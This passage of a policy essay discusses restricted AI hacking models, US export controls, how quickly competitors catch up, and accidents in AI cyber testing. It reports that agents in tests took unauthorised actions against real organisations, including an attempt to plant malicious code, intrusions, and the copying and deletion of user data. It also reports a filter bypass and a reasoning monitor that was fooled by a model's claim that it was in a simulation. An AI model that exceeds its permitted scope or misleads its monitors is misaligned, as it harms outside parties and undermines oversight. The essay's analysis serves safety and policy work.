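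Defenders can also benefit from a restricted model without being able to give it instructions. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a malicious user cannot ask the model for an attack. For plants, scanning would work best if equipment makers did it, because a utility that buys a PLC does not normally receive the source code.

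### Export controls on a model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government went further than any developer's rules and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied even to those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

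The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's filters. The method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order withheld little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion.

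On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a legal power for the government to block the release of unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

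Export controls work on a closed model because the developer can turn it off, but they cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already copied. The United States also has little control over what a Chinese developer releases. Export controls can interfere with defence as well. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that a foreign employee's use of a controlled model inside the United States may count as an export, even if the model is hidden inside another product. A utility that has foreign engineers or relies on a security company abroad could lose a defensive tool despite doing nothing wrong.

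An executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse in which US government agencies share information about software flaws, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse could help with industrial flaws that have no fix if it can warn plant owners about them without publishing the attacks.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a model gives defenders time only until attackers can get something similar. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with comparable hacking skills. About a month later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had taken over AISI's simulated office network in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on some shorter hacking tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

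A difference of one success could easily be chance, and AISI later scored GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10, the same as the April version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI had therefore roughly matched that version on the office network within a month, but Anthropic's newer version was ahead on both the office and industrial ranges.

OpenAI also kept strong filters on its public models and vetted the people who could use them with fewer, so a second restricted model does not make the same skills available to everyone. The head start over attackers depends more on when somebody releases a comparable model without effective safeguards. The best available guide is AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. That estimate is consistent with an assessment by CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, which found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall capability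 to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Neither estimate establishes when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it still trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

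Software companies can fix a lot in that time, but plants usually cannot. If an equipment maker used early access to find a flaw in the town's PLC, and the utility installed the fix a year later, attackers might already have had a comparable model for months. A utility that used that time to take the PLC off the internet would be safer regardless of when the fix arrived. The head start therefore helps plants most if it prompts owners to take steps that don't depend on patches.

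Restricting access would be hard to justify if the chosen organisations found thousands of flaws but plants stayed as easy to attack as before. Anthropic admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, which is some evidence of this, although the programme was only six months old. Restricting access would also be hard to justify if attackers with open-weight models did as much damage as those with the best closed ones. That is more plausible for plants with exposed controllers and default passwords than for well-protected plants.

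### Accidents during cyber testing

Tests of AI attackers have affected people outside the tests. In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

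Anthropic disclosed accidents with more serious effects in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In one case, a model copied a company's user data and deleted records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the tests took place with Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. It notified everyone affected.

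AISI's and Anthropic's figures imply very different accident rates. AISI's agents acted improperly in about one run in 12. Anthropic's first review found that six of some 141,000 runs had led to intrusions, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk in another test. AISI's exercise was unusually difficult and gave agents access to the internet, and most of the improper actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. Anthropic's first review covered many kinds of exercise and missed at least one intrusion.

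Both organisations changed how they test. AISI now requires staff to justify giving an agent access to the internet. It is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that agents can complete each task in the intended way. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It resumed them with similar monitoring, and now asks testing partners to isolate tests from the internet by default, tell the model explicitly what it may attack, and check the isolation before each test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes pausing some of the higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks.

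These measures would probably have prevented most of the known accidents, but monitoring is not fully reliable. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, the monitors that block actions in real time caught them. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

Newer models are not consistently safer either. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. But AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

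The known accidents involved ordinary IT systems. An agent that reached the controls of a working plant by mistake could do physical damage that restoring a backup would not fix, such as burning out a pump. Industrial testers can, however, physically disconnect a laboratory from everything outside it, so a test on a disconnected model plant is much easier to justify than one on a network with a route to real equipment.

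### Whether to halt some of the work

Anthropic supports a limited form of the case for a halt. Its pauses lasted only until it had better safeguards, so they were not a judgement that the research does more harm than good. It also says the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development as soon as possible. Some of its leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination. Anthropic could slow its work on its own, but some of its competitors might not slow theirs.

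If one laboratory stopped researching industrial attacks, attackers could still use open-weight models, and defenders would lose results such as the three-hour reconstruction of an attack that Anthropic reported. Defenders would lose less from a narrower halt. For example, researchers could decline to build working attacks on safety systems that have no available fix, since these would help attackers far more than owners. They could still test whether a plant can detect an intruder on the way to such a system.

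The case for a halt would weaken if testers completed many thousands of runs under the new safeguards without an accident and what they learned made plants measurably harder to attack. Someone other than the testers would need to confirm the accident record, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has begun to do this. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to staff and records, including confidential information, for at least eight weeks. Independent review could also settle part of the dispute over publication, because a reviewer can check a claim about a dangerous test without anyone publishing the attack.
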